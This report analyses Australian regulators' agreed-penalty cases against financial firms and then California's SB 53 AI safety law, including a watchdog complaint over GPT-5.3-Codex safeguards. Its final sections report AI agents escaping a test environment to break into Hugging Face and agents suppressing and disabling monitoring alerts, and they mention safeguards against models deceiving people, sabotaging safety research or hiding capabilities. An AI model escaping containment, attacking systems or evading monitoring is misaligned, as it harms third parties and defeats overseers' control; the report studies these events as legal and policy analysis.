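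The formula also leaves out clients' losses, which a selfish firm might ignore. Some of FIIG's clients now have to worry about who has their personal details. Justice Derrington recognised that their losses could be significant, although nobody could quantify them. He still considered a higher penalty less necessary because FIIG had borne most of the known cost. This reasoning is a little generous to FIIG, because a firm knows what it paid its consultants after a data theft, but its clients may not find out for years how much they have lost.

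### What nobody contested

FIIG agreed with ASIC on the facts, the security measures it should have had, the breaches and the penalty, so Justice Derrington had no opposing argument to consider. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer acknowledged that the parties had not contested the specific steps the law required, but still advised other businesses to compare their own security with the agreed measures. Allens' *Lessons learned from ASIC's enforcement action against FIIG* (2026) described ASIC's account of those measures as showing an "increasingly prescriptive approach".

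The advice is sensible. Few firms want to risk litigation by omitting a control that ASIC has already treated as necessary, and the list gives them much more guidance than the word "adequate". The list is also more specific than the settlement that Justice Perram refused in the home loans case, where ASIC and Westpac could not say what the breach was.

But a firm that contested a case would have good reasons to dispute the list. Justice Perram and Justice Downes had both given no weight to earlier judgments in which the parties agreed on the law. FIIG's measures also reflect the size of one business and the threats it faced between 2019 and 2023. FIIG lacked so many controls that its case was easy to decide. The judgment does not settle whether a firm with good monitoring and trained staff would breach the duty by taking 45 days to install a critical update instead of 30.

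The Fortnum case might have tested these questions, but Fortnum admitted failing to manage the risks adequately. ASIC had filed the case in the Supreme Court of New South Wales in July 2025, and the court was still setting dates for filing evidence late that year, according to updates that ASIC (2025) added to its announcement. After a hearing on 2 October 2026, Justice Black ordered Fortnum on 12 October to pay a $1.35 million penalty and $250,000 towards ASIC's costs.

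*Fortnum Private Wealth handed AU$1.35m fine for cybersecurity failures* (Brearley, 2026) reports that the judge accepted that the breaches were not deliberate and that Fortnum had cooperated. Sarah Court, by then ASIC's chair, described the case as ASIC's third outcome against a licensed firm over cyber security. All three rested on admissions, as did APRA's case against Bendigo, so none of the judges had to choose between rival experts on how much security was enough.

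## ANZ, HSBC, Mercer and Netwealth: admitted breaches and agreed penalties

ASIC obtained a record $830 million in civil penalties in 2025–26, about eight times the $104.1 million that ASIC (2025) reported for the previous year. At least a third of that came from firms that, like FIIG, admitted their breaches and joined ASIC in proposing a penalty to a judge. Hayne wanted courts to decide the consequences of misconduct, so it matters how much the judges in these cases decided for themselves.

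Two firms account for about two-thirds of the total penalties. ASIC (2026) lists a $300 million penalty against Union Standard, which sold contracts for difference (bets on the price movement of an asset the customer never owns). ANZ's penalties came to $250 million. The remaining penalties add up to $280 million, which is still far more than the previous year's total.

The increase probably came mainly from larger individual penalties, which the higher maximums since March 2019 made possible. ASIC (2026) counted only 20% more civil enforcement proceedings over five years, too few to explain most of the increase. ASIC also relied less on out-of-court agreements. Its *Summary of enforcement outcomes* records five enforceable undertakings in the second half of 2025, about half the rate in the decade that Hayne examined. It also records 23 new civil cases. Since ASIC counted 32 for the full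 year, it seems to have filed only nine in the first half of 2026, so the record total may be hard to repeat.

### How an agreed penalty works

The firm first admits specific breaches. It and ASIC then write a statement of agreed facts, which the judge can treat as proved without hearing witnesses, and file joint submissions on the law and the penalty. If the agreed facts satisfy the judge that the firm breached a civil penalty provision, she must declare the breach and specify the conduct. (Justice Perram refused the settlement in the Westpac home loans case largely on this point.) She must also decide whether the proposed penalty is appropriate.

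The authority for accepting agreed penalties is the High Court's 2015 decision in *Commonwealth v Director, Fair Work Building Industry Inspectorate*. Justice Bennett (2026) quoted its central passage in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v HSBC Bank Australia Limited*. If the judge is persuaded that the agreed facts are accurate and the penalty is appropriate, it is "highly desirable in practice" to accept the penalty. The High Court reasoned that predictable results help to avoid long trials, which frees judges and investigators for other work.

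The rule gives the judge limited freedom to reject an agreed penalty. A range of penalties may be appropriate, and a judge will normally approve a sum within that range even if she would have chosen a different one. Suppose that anything from $30 million to $50 million would be appropriate, and that the judge would have ordered $40 million after a trial. If the firm offers $30 million and ASIC accepts to avoid the risk and cost of a trial, the judge has little reason to refuse. Agreed penalties are therefore likely to fall towards the bottom of the range.

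Judges know about this risk. In a 2021 case against Volkswagen, the Full Court warned that a regulator may have been "too pragmatic" in reaching a settlement. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Australia and New Zealand Banking Group*, Justice Beach (2025) relied on that passage when he ordered ANZ to pay more than it had agreed to.

### What the four firms admitted

ANZ settled four cases together. The most serious concerned the sale of $14 billion of government bonds on 19 April 2023. ANZ was the "duration manager", a bank that takes on interest rate risk in the sale and can trade bond futures to offset it. Futures prices helped set the bond price, so heavy selling of futures around the time of pricing could reduce what the government received. ANZ had told the government's debt office that it would be open about its trading and limit its effect on the market. It sold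 few futures earlier in the day, then a large volume shortly before and during the call that set the bond price. It gave the debt office misleading reports afterwards.

ANZ also gave the debt office false bond trading figures for almost two years, overstating its 2021–22 turnover by 41%. The debt office used such figures when choosing banks for future sales. The other three cases concerned retail customers. ASIC's *Federal Court orders $250 million combined penalties against ANZ* (2025) describes how the bank failed to respond to 488 people who asked for help with financial hardship, did not pay some savers the interest it had advertised, and failed to refund fees it had charged to thousands of dead customers.

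HSBC's Australian bank admitted to poor protection against scams. From May 2023 it could stop suspicious payments in real time on some of its fast payment channels, but it did not add such a system to the channel for payments between HSBC accounts until May 2024. ASIC's barrister explained at the hearing that a scammer could send a victim's money to an HSBC account in a false name and then overseas (Neilson, 2026, *Court accepts HSBC's 'sincere' apology for scam failures despite evidence gaps*).

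HSBC was also slow to help customers afterwards. It subscribed to the ePayments Code, a voluntary industry code that normally gives a bank 45 days to investigate an unauthorised payment and has rules on who bears the loss. HSBC promised in its customer contracts to follow the code, but its internal procedures did not refer to the deadlines or apply the rules. It took more than 45 days to investigate 87% of 1,022 customer reports. It also had no adequate process for telling customers how to regain access to accounts it had blocked.

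Mercer runs a superannuation fund with about a million members. Since October 2021, following criticism by Hayne, licensed firms have had to tell ASIC about any investigation lasting more than 30 days into a possible significant breach, even if it finds no breach. Mercer's database could not record when an investigation began. Justice Button (2026), in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Mercer Superannuation (Australia) Limited*, found that Mercer had reported one investigation more than two months late and had not reported seven others. Mercer then gave ASIC wrong information about the one it had reported. In October 2023 it answered "not known" when asked whether the problem affected any customers, although its records had listed 231 affected customers since May.

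Netwealth runs an online platform where people choose investments for their superannuation. In March 2021 it added two options from the First Guardian Master Fund without finding out enough about what the fund owned. Netwealth staff thought both options were illiquid, meaning investors might struggle to get their money out, but Netwealth did not disclose this on the platform until December 2022. Members could put almost their entire account into the two options. When First Guardian stopped withdrawals in May 2024, Netwealth members had about $100.6 million in them.

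| | ANZ | HSBC | Mercer | Netwealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it admitted the breaches | Before ASIC sued | After both sides had filed evidence | After ASIC sued | Early, avoiding a contested case |
| Penalty proposed | $240 million | $35 million | $10.3 million | None |
| Penalty ordered | $250 million | $35 million | $10.3 million | None |
| Judge's view of the proposal | Too low for the false turnover figures | "Somewhat on the lower side" | One part perhaps low | No occasion to consider a penalty |

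### What the judges did with the agreements

Justice Beach raised the penalty for the misleading turnover data to $40 million, from the $30 million that ANZ and ASIC had proposed. He accepted that ANZ had not intended to deceive the debt office, but thought it had probably deceived it for a long time. The errors were large, and all but one favoured ANZ. The bank had also knowingly counted trades between its own trading books without disclosing this. He concluded that its conduct had "no redeeming feature whatsoever". The court otherwise ordered the agreed sums, as ANZ (2025) confirmed, so the change increased the total by only 4%.

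ASIC estimated that ANZ's trading had cost the government about $26 million, because the futures price fell by two basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) in the 45 minutes before pricing, and each basis point was worth about $13 million. ANZ denied causing any loss. Justice Beach made no finding, because he could not tell what the price would have been if ANZ had traded properly. A trial might have produced expert evidence on that. ANZ's penalty over the bond sale therefore rests on the risk it created and its dishonourable treatment of its client, not on any proven loss.

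In the HSBC case, the agreed facts recorded that HSBC, "including senior management", knew of the backlog of fraud investigations and knew that the bank was not always complying with the code. Neilson reports that Justice Bennett asked how senior these managers were and how long they had known, and that nobody had given her direct evidence of either. "People's hair should be on fire if they were aware they were in breach", she said. She accepted the answer from HSBC's barrister that the managers were mainly in operational roles in the fraud team, and that ASIC did not allege that senior executives or the board had knowingly ignored the problem.

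Bennett cited senior managers' knowledge as one reason the slow investigations deserved the largest part of the penalty, $22.5 million, but the public still cannot tell who those managers were or how they responded. ASIC and HSBC chose to describe the managers' knowledge in general terms, and a judge who decides a case on agreed facts has no witnesses to question. No individual was a defendant in any of the four cases, although Hughes had said in 2019 that ASIC should proceed against responsible individuals where appropriate.

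Bennett approved the $35 million even though she thought it somewhat low. Justice Button also said she might have ordered somewhat more for Mercer's inaccurate reports if the parties had not proposed a figure. These comments are what one would expect if firms bargain towards the bottom of the range, though two comments don't prove that agreed penalties are generally too small.

ASIC and Mercer had proposed a single penalty, and Button prompted them to divide it between the three kinds of breach. She also questioned whether a poor system for reporting to ASIC could breach the "efficiently, honestly and fairly" duty, because the duty applies to the financial services a firm provides, and most earlier cases about poor systems had concerned services to customers. After further submissions, she held that a poor reporting system could breach the duty, because reports allow ASIC to intervene and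 encourage firms to deal with problems that may hurt members. This extends the duty to a firm's dealings with its regulator. But Mercer and ASIC argued for the same answer, so a firm that contests a similar case could still ask another judge to disagree.

In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Netwealth Investments Limited*, Justice McEvoy (2026) declared that two Netwealth companies had breached the broad duty. He held that he did not need to consider a penalty because ASIC had not asked for one. Under an enforceable undertaking, which ASIC accepted on the day it sued, Netwealth had paid $100.7 million to 1,080 investors. This was the amount they had put into First Guardian minus what they had taken out, so they recovered their capital but received nothing for lost earnings. Netwealth also compensated people who had already sold their holdings.

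ASIC cited the compensation, Netwealth's early cooperation and the public interest in returning retirement savings quickly as reasons not to seek a penalty. These are good reasons, and the outcome is much better than the 2018 undertakings, in which ANZ and the Commonwealth Bank acknowledged only that ASIC's concerns were reasonable. Netwealth admitted a breach, and a judge declared it. The compensation was also a heavier burden than the banks' refunds of fees they had collected themselves, because Netwealth had to replace money that its members had invested in someone else's fund.

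Even so, this case fits Hayne's principle least well. A penalty was available for the whole period, and ASIC alone decided not to seek one. Hayne had argued that ASIC could have a firm punished and still get customers their money back. ASIC could have asked for a small penalty and told the judge about the compensation, letting him decide how much credit it deserved. But Netwealth might then have been less willing to pay so quickly, and it is hard to blame ASIC for putting 1,080 people's savings first.

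The four cases produced the admissions and public denunciation that Hayne had demanded, and in three of them the firm also paid a substantial penalty. They did less to clarify the law. In the HSBC case, Bennett left open whether "efficiently, honestly and fairly" is a single standard, because HSBC had breached the duty on either reading. In the Netwealth case, McEvoy adopted principles that treat the phrase as one standard, but Netwealth and ASIC had agreed on those principles.

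### The broad duty's share of the $830 million

It would be wrong to credit the broad duty with the whole record. The judges in four matters, including FIIG, made it possible to separate penalties under section 912A of the Corporations Act (or the matching duty in the credit statute) from the rest:

| Case | Section 912A or its credit equivalent | Other provisions |
|---|---|---|
| ANZ, bond sale and turnover data | $13 million | $122 million |
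| HSBC | $35 million | None |
| Mercer | $4.1 million | $6.2 million |
| FIIG | $2.5 million | None |
| Total | $54.6 million | $128.2 million |

The first column is about 7% of $830 million. This share slightly overstates the role of the broad duty, because the ANZ and FIIG sums also cover other paragraphs of section 912A, such as those on training and resources.

The share is probably higher than 7%, since other cases also involved the duty. ASIC's announcements do not break down ANZ's $115 million for the retail cases or Westpac's $26 million by provision. If both sums were entirely for breaches of the duty, the share would be 24%, but that is too high because ANZ's penalties also covered misleading statements about interest rates. Courts ordered roughly another $100 million against other firms in the second half of 2025, and some of that was probably for breaches of the duty too. Australasian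 Lawyer's *ASIC sees $350m in civil penalties and $583m flowing back to Australians* lists NAB, Cbus, RAMS and Australian Unity among those firms.

Union Standard's $300 million penalty makes up 36% of the record year's total. ASIC attributes it to serious misconduct and failures that affected retail investors in contracts for difference, and ASIC's summary of the year does not mention the broad duty. Macquarie Securities paid $35 million for misreporting short sales, and the operator of Snaffle paid $33.5 million for overcharging on credit contracts. Most of the money therefore seems to have come from penalties under laws more specific than the broad duty.

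Penalty amounts are an imperfect measure of the duty's usefulness, though. In the ANZ bond case, ASIC could rely on laws against unconscionable conduct and misleading statements, which covered the bank's worst conduct. The breach of the broad duty largely repeated those findings, so it added little to the penalty. In the HSBC case, the whole penalty rested on the duty. The ePayments Code is voluntary, but ASIC could argue that a bank fails to provide its services properly if it promises to follow the code and then builds no system for doing so. Bennett wanted the penalty to deter other subscribers from treating their commitments under the code as less than binding.

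### Do the penalties deter?

Deterrence is the main purpose of civil penalties in Australian law, but there is surprisingly little evidence that they deter. Neither Bennett nor Button cited any study of whether earlier penalties had changed firms' behaviour. They asked whether the sum had enough "sting", a word from an earlier High Court decision. Comparing penalties across cases does not help much either. In a 2020 judgment that Bennett quoted, Beach had described such figures as the product of "opaque intuitive synthesis", from which nobody can work out the weight of any one factor.

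Between 2017 and 2023, courts ordered ANZ to pay penalties totalling $75.9 million in seven other ASIC cases. Four included breaches of the broad duty or its equivalent in the credit statute. The 2017 case concerned attempts to manipulate an interest rate benchmark, and about five and a half years later ANZ's traders put pressure on the price of a government bond. Beach took the earlier cases into account but gave them limited weight.

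ANZ's problems with savings interest began in 2013, before any of the seven penalties, so the bank was not ignoring a penalty when they started. The bond sale is better evidence that penalties failed to deter ANZ, because it came after at least four of the seven judgments. But the largest of the seven penalties was $25 million, a small sum for a bank of ANZ's size. The bank's record suggests that penalties on that scale were not enough of a deterrent, and it will take some years to find out whether $250 million is more effective.

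Publicity also seems to have had a limited effect. In 2018 Hayne exposed that NAB had kept deducting advice fees from dead customers' accounts, yet ANZ failed to refund fees charged to dead customers between July 2019 and June 2023. These fees were of a different kind, and ANZ's systems could not identify which ones it should refund, but ANZ might have checked for the problem if it had learned from NAB's exposure.

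The $250 million penalty was less than 4% of ANZ's profit of about $6.6 billion in the year to September 2024, or about two weeks' profit. A more useful comparison is with the bank's gain from the misconduct. ANZ earned $9.98 million as duration manager, offered to pay the government an equal sum, and received an $85 million penalty for its conduct in the sale. Under the formula used for fees for no service, these figures mean that the misconduct would have been profitable only if the chance of detection was below about 11%. For the NAB trustees in 2020, the threshold was 67%.

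Even 11% may not be reassuring. Beach noted that the futures market is anonymous and that the debt office could not have detected ANZ's trading at the time. The calculation also leaves out the prestige and future business that came with the role. But ANZ would have earned at least part of the $9.98 million by trading honestly, so its gain from misconduct was smaller.

Bennett reasoned that HSBC must have saved money by delaying spending on fraud controls, but nobody could say how much, so the saving cannot be compared with the $35 million penalty. The penalty was severe if the delayed controls would have cost $5 million, but less than the saving if they would have cost $50 million. It was about 0.1% of the roughly $30 billion that HSBC's parent made before tax in 2025.

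Mercer's $10.3 million penalty was 2.6 times the trustee company's 2025 profit, and Button relied on that profit in finding that the penalty would deter. This comparison makes the penalty look heavier than it was, because the trustee had no employees. Its parent company supplied the staff and the deficient systems, and was the company that could fix the problem. The penalty was about a tenth of the parent's annual profit of $106 million.

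ASIC could produce better evidence by, for instance, comparing how several banks handled hardship requests before and after the judgments against ANZ and Westpac, to see whether banks that were not defendants improved. In its 2015 decision, the High Court invited regulators to advise judges on the penalty needed to secure compliance in an industry. That advice would be more persuasive if ASIC could cite measured changes in conduct.

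### Does litigation make firms less candid?

Critics of "why not litigate?" had predicted that firms would stop telling ASIC about their problems. At first sight, Mercer's case supports that prediction. Between 2022 and 2024, its auditor, Deloitte, warned several times that incidents had been open for more than 30 days without a report to ASIC, and that Mercer was reporting less than most similar funds.

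But the second part of the warning counts against the critics' explanation, because similar funds faced the same regulator and the same risk of a lawsuit, yet reported more. Fear of ASIC therefore cannot by itself explain why Mercer reported so little. The court's account suggests that the causes were a weak database and a misunderstanding. For 13 months from May 2023, Mercer's staff believed that an investigation began only when an internal panel assessed the incident. Legally, it began when somebody first gathered information about a possible significant breach. ASIC accepted that Mercer had not deliberately tried to mislead it, but Mercer's senior managers had seen the auditors' warnings and kept relying on the same system.

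The rise in breach reports that Hughes cited in 2019 is too old to settle whether firms have become more open. Later totals are not comparable with it because the law of October 2021 changed what firms had to report, so a later rise could simply reflect the new rules. The reform itself should encourage candour, because an employee can now report an investigation without first concluding that her firm committed a serious breach. A firm can still avoid reporting by being slow to recognise that an investigation has begun, as Mercer was.

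Lawsuits evidently don't stop firms from cooperating once ASIC has found a problem. ANZ admitted liability before ASIC filed its cases, and HSBC let its staff meet investigators voluntarily, although some of its early answers to ASIC's formal requests were poor. Firms have a good reason to cooperate at that stage, because judges reduce penalties for cooperation. A harder test of a firm's willingness to cooperate is whether it reports a problem that ASIC might never discover.

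The penalties give a bank a rather weak reason to report its own breaches. ANZ paid $48 million for the false turnover data and only $2 million for failing to report the matter to ASIC. A bank that expected an honest report to lead to the same $48 million penalty would expect to save money by staying silent, unless it put the chance of discovery above 96%. Nobody has suggested that ANZ reasoned this way. A risk manager wrongly decided that the matter was not reportable. A firm that comes forward can also hope for a lower penalty or no lawsuit, but Beach did not quantify the credit for cooperation, so another bank cannot work out how much it would gain by reporting.

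Button set a single penalty of $5.3 million for Mercer's 15 failures to report. If that sum is divided equally among the failures, each of the seven investigations that Mercer never reported cost it about $707,000, for two failures each. The one it reported late cost about $1.29 million, because Mercer was also penalised $937,500 for inaccurate statements in its updates to ASIC. The law did not require those updates, although ASIC had made clear in its guidance that it expected them. Mercer could have avoided the extra penalty by checking its own database, so the judge was right to treat the errors as breaches. But a cautious compliance officer who reads the judgment may decide to send ASIC fewer voluntary updates. ASIC could reduce that risk by seeking much higher penalties for failing to report than for reporting carelessly.

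## California's SB 53 and the complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex

HSBC paid $35 million partly because it had promised customers it would follow a voluntary code and then built no system for doing so. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) similarly holds large developers of very advanced AI models to their own promises. They must publish a document on how they limit catastrophic risks, and then follow it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

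Within six weeks, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the new law. The dispute was over the meaning of a document OpenAI had written.

### Who must publish a framework

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained or started to train such a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. (American sums are in US dollars.) Affiliates' revenue counts, so a small AI laboratory owned by a huge corporation can be a large developer. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model, but it does not need a framework.

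The framework is a set of written procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if the model could foreseeably contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
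- the model carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

A developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include the capabilities it would regard as dangerous, the precautions it takes when a model reaches them, its use of outside assessors, and the risks of using a model internally before release. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and of the other steps it took to fulfil the framework.

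### A standard the developer writes

Developers must address all ten subjects, but they decide what to promise about each. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators written shortly before the bill passed, said that the bill prescribed no particular standards and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

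Suppose one developer promises to run a fixed set of tests before every release and to delay the release if an outside laboratory objects to the results. A second promises to do whatever testing it considers appropriate. Both have described their approach. If both then release a model after a single afternoon of testing, the first has plainly broken the law, while the second can argue that an afternoon was appropriate. A developer therefore takes on more legal risk by making the more careful promise. Publication partly offsets this, because customers, employees and journalists can see that the second developer has promised very little.

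The developer can also change its promises. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. No official has to approve the change. The Act has no express rule on when a change takes effect, so a developer could perhaps drop a safeguard, release a model the next day and publish its justification almost a month later. A judge might well reject that reading, because the duty is to comply with a framework that the public can see.

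There are good reasons to let companies write the rules. They have much of the technical expertise, and AI changes so quickly that a detailed statute might soon be out of date. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve other researchers (2026), describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before legislators commit to firmer rules. On this account, developers design their own practices and disclose the evidence for them, and the government checks their claims. More than a year after Newsom signed the bill, California still had to decide, among other things, how detailed the developers' frameworks should be.

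The government has limited ability to check compliance with SB 53. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the American advocacy group ARI, objected that the law contains no systematic way to verify it. Enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. ARI quoted Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

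The Act's text mostly supports that criticism. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but the Act does not provide for inspections of those models. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns. The Act protects employees who assess or manage these risks if they report a violation, though a late amendment excluded contractors. Ziosi and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the law, agreed that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models.

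### False statements, incidents and penalties

SB 53 separately prohibits a large developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about whether it has implemented or complied with its framework, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances.

The exception covers only statements. If a developer honestly and reasonably misreads its own framework, skips a safeguard and announces that it has complied, the announcement may be lawful. But the Act has no similar exception for skipping the safeguard, so the Attorney General could still seek a penalty for the omission. Developers will no doubt argue that a reasonable interpretation of an unclear framework amounts to compliance.

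Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and theft of a model or loss of control over one if someone dies or is physically injured as a result. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. However, the deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

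California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A developer can be penalized for failing to publish a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident or failing to comply with its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. New York's version, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. Legislators cut California's maximum from $10 million during the negotiations that also removed the audits and added the good-faith exception.

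The section has no rule for counting violations. If a developer releases a model without a promised safeguard and leaves it on the market for 100 days, a judge could find one violation or perhaps 100.

### What the Midas Project alleged

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to classify the dangers of its models. A model at that level might help people do significant damage to computer systems. OpenAI applied the classification as a precaution, explaining in the accompanying safety report that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex reached the threshold.

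According to OpenAI's list, quoted in Fortune (2026), the safeguards that came with the classification included safety training, automated monitoring and special access rules for the most advanced capabilities. These mainly guard against people misusing the model, but the Midas Project's complaint was about protection against the model itself.

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Preparedness Framework also requires safeguards to stop a model with high cybersecurity risk from "going rogue", for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project argued that GPT-5.3-Codex had triggered this requirement and that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before the release.

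OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, although it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report, where it wrote that the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, and said it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53.

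| Model's cybersecurity risk | Long-range autonomy | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| High | No | Safeguards required | Not required |
| High | Uncertain | Safeguards required | Depends on how sure OpenAI has to be |

OpenAI's reading has a sensible purpose. A model that can break into computers but cannot stay on task for more than a few minutes is unlikely to do much damage on its own initiative. A developer could reasonably reserve its precautions against rogue behaviour for models that can both break into computers and work on their own for longer. But the framework may not have expressed that idea in February. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found them unambiguous, though he was not a neutral reader, since Encode had sponsored SB 53.

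The last row of the table may describe what OpenAI knew. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it used substitute tests, and its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, confirmed the result. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this ability, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

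OpenAI also seems to have treated two uncertainties differently. It assumed the model was dangerous in cybersecurity without definitive evidence, but accepted the reassuring answer on autonomy without a definitive test. Its evidence about autonomy may have been much better, but only its test results could show that.

The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. This seems right as a matter of good practice, since OpenAI wrote the framework and could have amended it at any time. Excusing developers when their wording is unclear would also give them a reason to write unclearly. But a developer penalized for a badly drafted promise may respond by making fewer promises, which SB 53 largely allows.

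Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A developer can choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, and only has to follow the plan and be honest about it.

### What a court would have to decide

The Midas Project cannot sue under SB 53, so a court would consider its allegations only if the Attorney General brought a case. The judge would then have to decide several questions, and OpenAI has most of the evidence.

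| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Did the Act cover OpenAI and this model? | Computing power used in training; the previous year's revenue |
| What did the framework require on 5 February? | The version then in force; drafts and internal guidance; testimony from the people who wrote and applied it |
| Did the safety report explain the framework or change it? | Dated versions; any published justification for a change |
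| Did the model have long-range autonomy? | OpenAI's substitute tests; the Safety Advisory Group's records; independent tests |
| Which safeguards were working at the release? | Engineering records; monitoring logs; testimony from staff |
| Was OpenAI's claim of compliance false and, if so, was it honest and reasonable? | What the people who approved it knew, and when |
| How serious was any violation, and how many were there? | How long the model was available without the safeguards, and to how many people |

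The second question would probably decide the case, and the Act gives no rule for interpreting a framework. A judge could ask what OpenAI meant, which would make its internal documents and witnesses very important. Or she could ask what an informed member of the public would have understood, and OpenAI's private intentions would then matter much less. Asking what the public would have understood fits the Act's purpose better, because legislators wanted published frameworks to increase public trust and accountability, and frameworks cannot do that if only the company knows what they mean. But a judge may hesitate to penalise a company for choosing one of two fair readings.

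OpenAI's past practice would be little help, because no earlier model had received the High classification in cybersecurity. A judge might learn more from how OpenAI treated later models. If it applied the extra safeguards to every later model with that classification, regardless of the model's autonomy, its February explanation would look less convincing.

On the Midas Project's reading, the trial could be fairly short, because the Attorney General would only have to show that the framework required the safeguards and that they were missing. On OpenAI's reading, he would also have to prove that the model had long-range autonomy, probably with rival experts and no agreed test. That uncertainty would help OpenAI, since the Attorney General has to prove the violation. But if the framework required OpenAI to rule out long-range autonomy before omitting the safeguards, its admission that it had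 no definitive test would count heavily against it.

It also matters whether the safety report changed the framework. OpenAI had nothing more to publish if the report only explained what the framework had always meant. But if the report added a condition, OpenAI had to publish a modified framework and a justification within 30 days. It would also have to explain how a condition announced with the model could excuse it from an earlier promise.

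The Attorney General could get most of this evidence with a subpoena. SB 53 helps slightly, because a developer that removes sensitive passages from a published document must keep the full version for five years.

### What has followed

The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December 2026, ten months later, there was no publicly known suit for a penalty under SB 53, over GPT-5.3-Codex or anything else. The lack of a known suit is weak evidence that OpenAI complied, because the office may have investigated privately, lacked the staff or decided that a penalty of at most $1 million did not justify a trial about ambiguous wording.

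In July 2026, a much more serious incident overshadowed the complaint. AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. KQED reported that the agents carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. OpenAI attributed the incident to several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. These were later models, so the attack does not establish how autonomous GPT-5.3-Codex was in February.

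The state concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the hack under SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That conclusion is understandable because, although OpenAI had lost control of its models, the law's definitions count loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Legislators had amended the bill so that some kinds of incident are reportable only if they result in actual harm. Without that amendment, the state might have reached a different conclusion. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that it had been a mistake to replace his broader 2024 bill, which Newsom vetoed, with a narrower law.

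The decision on reporting does not settle whether OpenAI complied with its framework. SB 53 requires the framework to address catastrophic risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight. If OpenAI had promised particular controls for its test environments and then left them out, it could have violated the Act even without a reportable incident.

An incident that OpenAI disclosed in October comes closer to SB 53's definition of a reportable incident. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI would have had to report this only if the agents used deception and showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Outsiders cannot easily check whether it filed a report, because the Act exempts these reports from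 California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries of the reports, but without naming anyone.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. One expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering its competitors.

### The Attorney General sues under other laws

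In September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November.

The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which allows a court to stop conduct that unreasonably endangers or disturbs a whole community. Both are older and broader than SB 53, which the caption does not cite.

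Bonta alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. He says OpenAI had removed safeguards from the models for testing, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. He also says OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He told Boone that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports.

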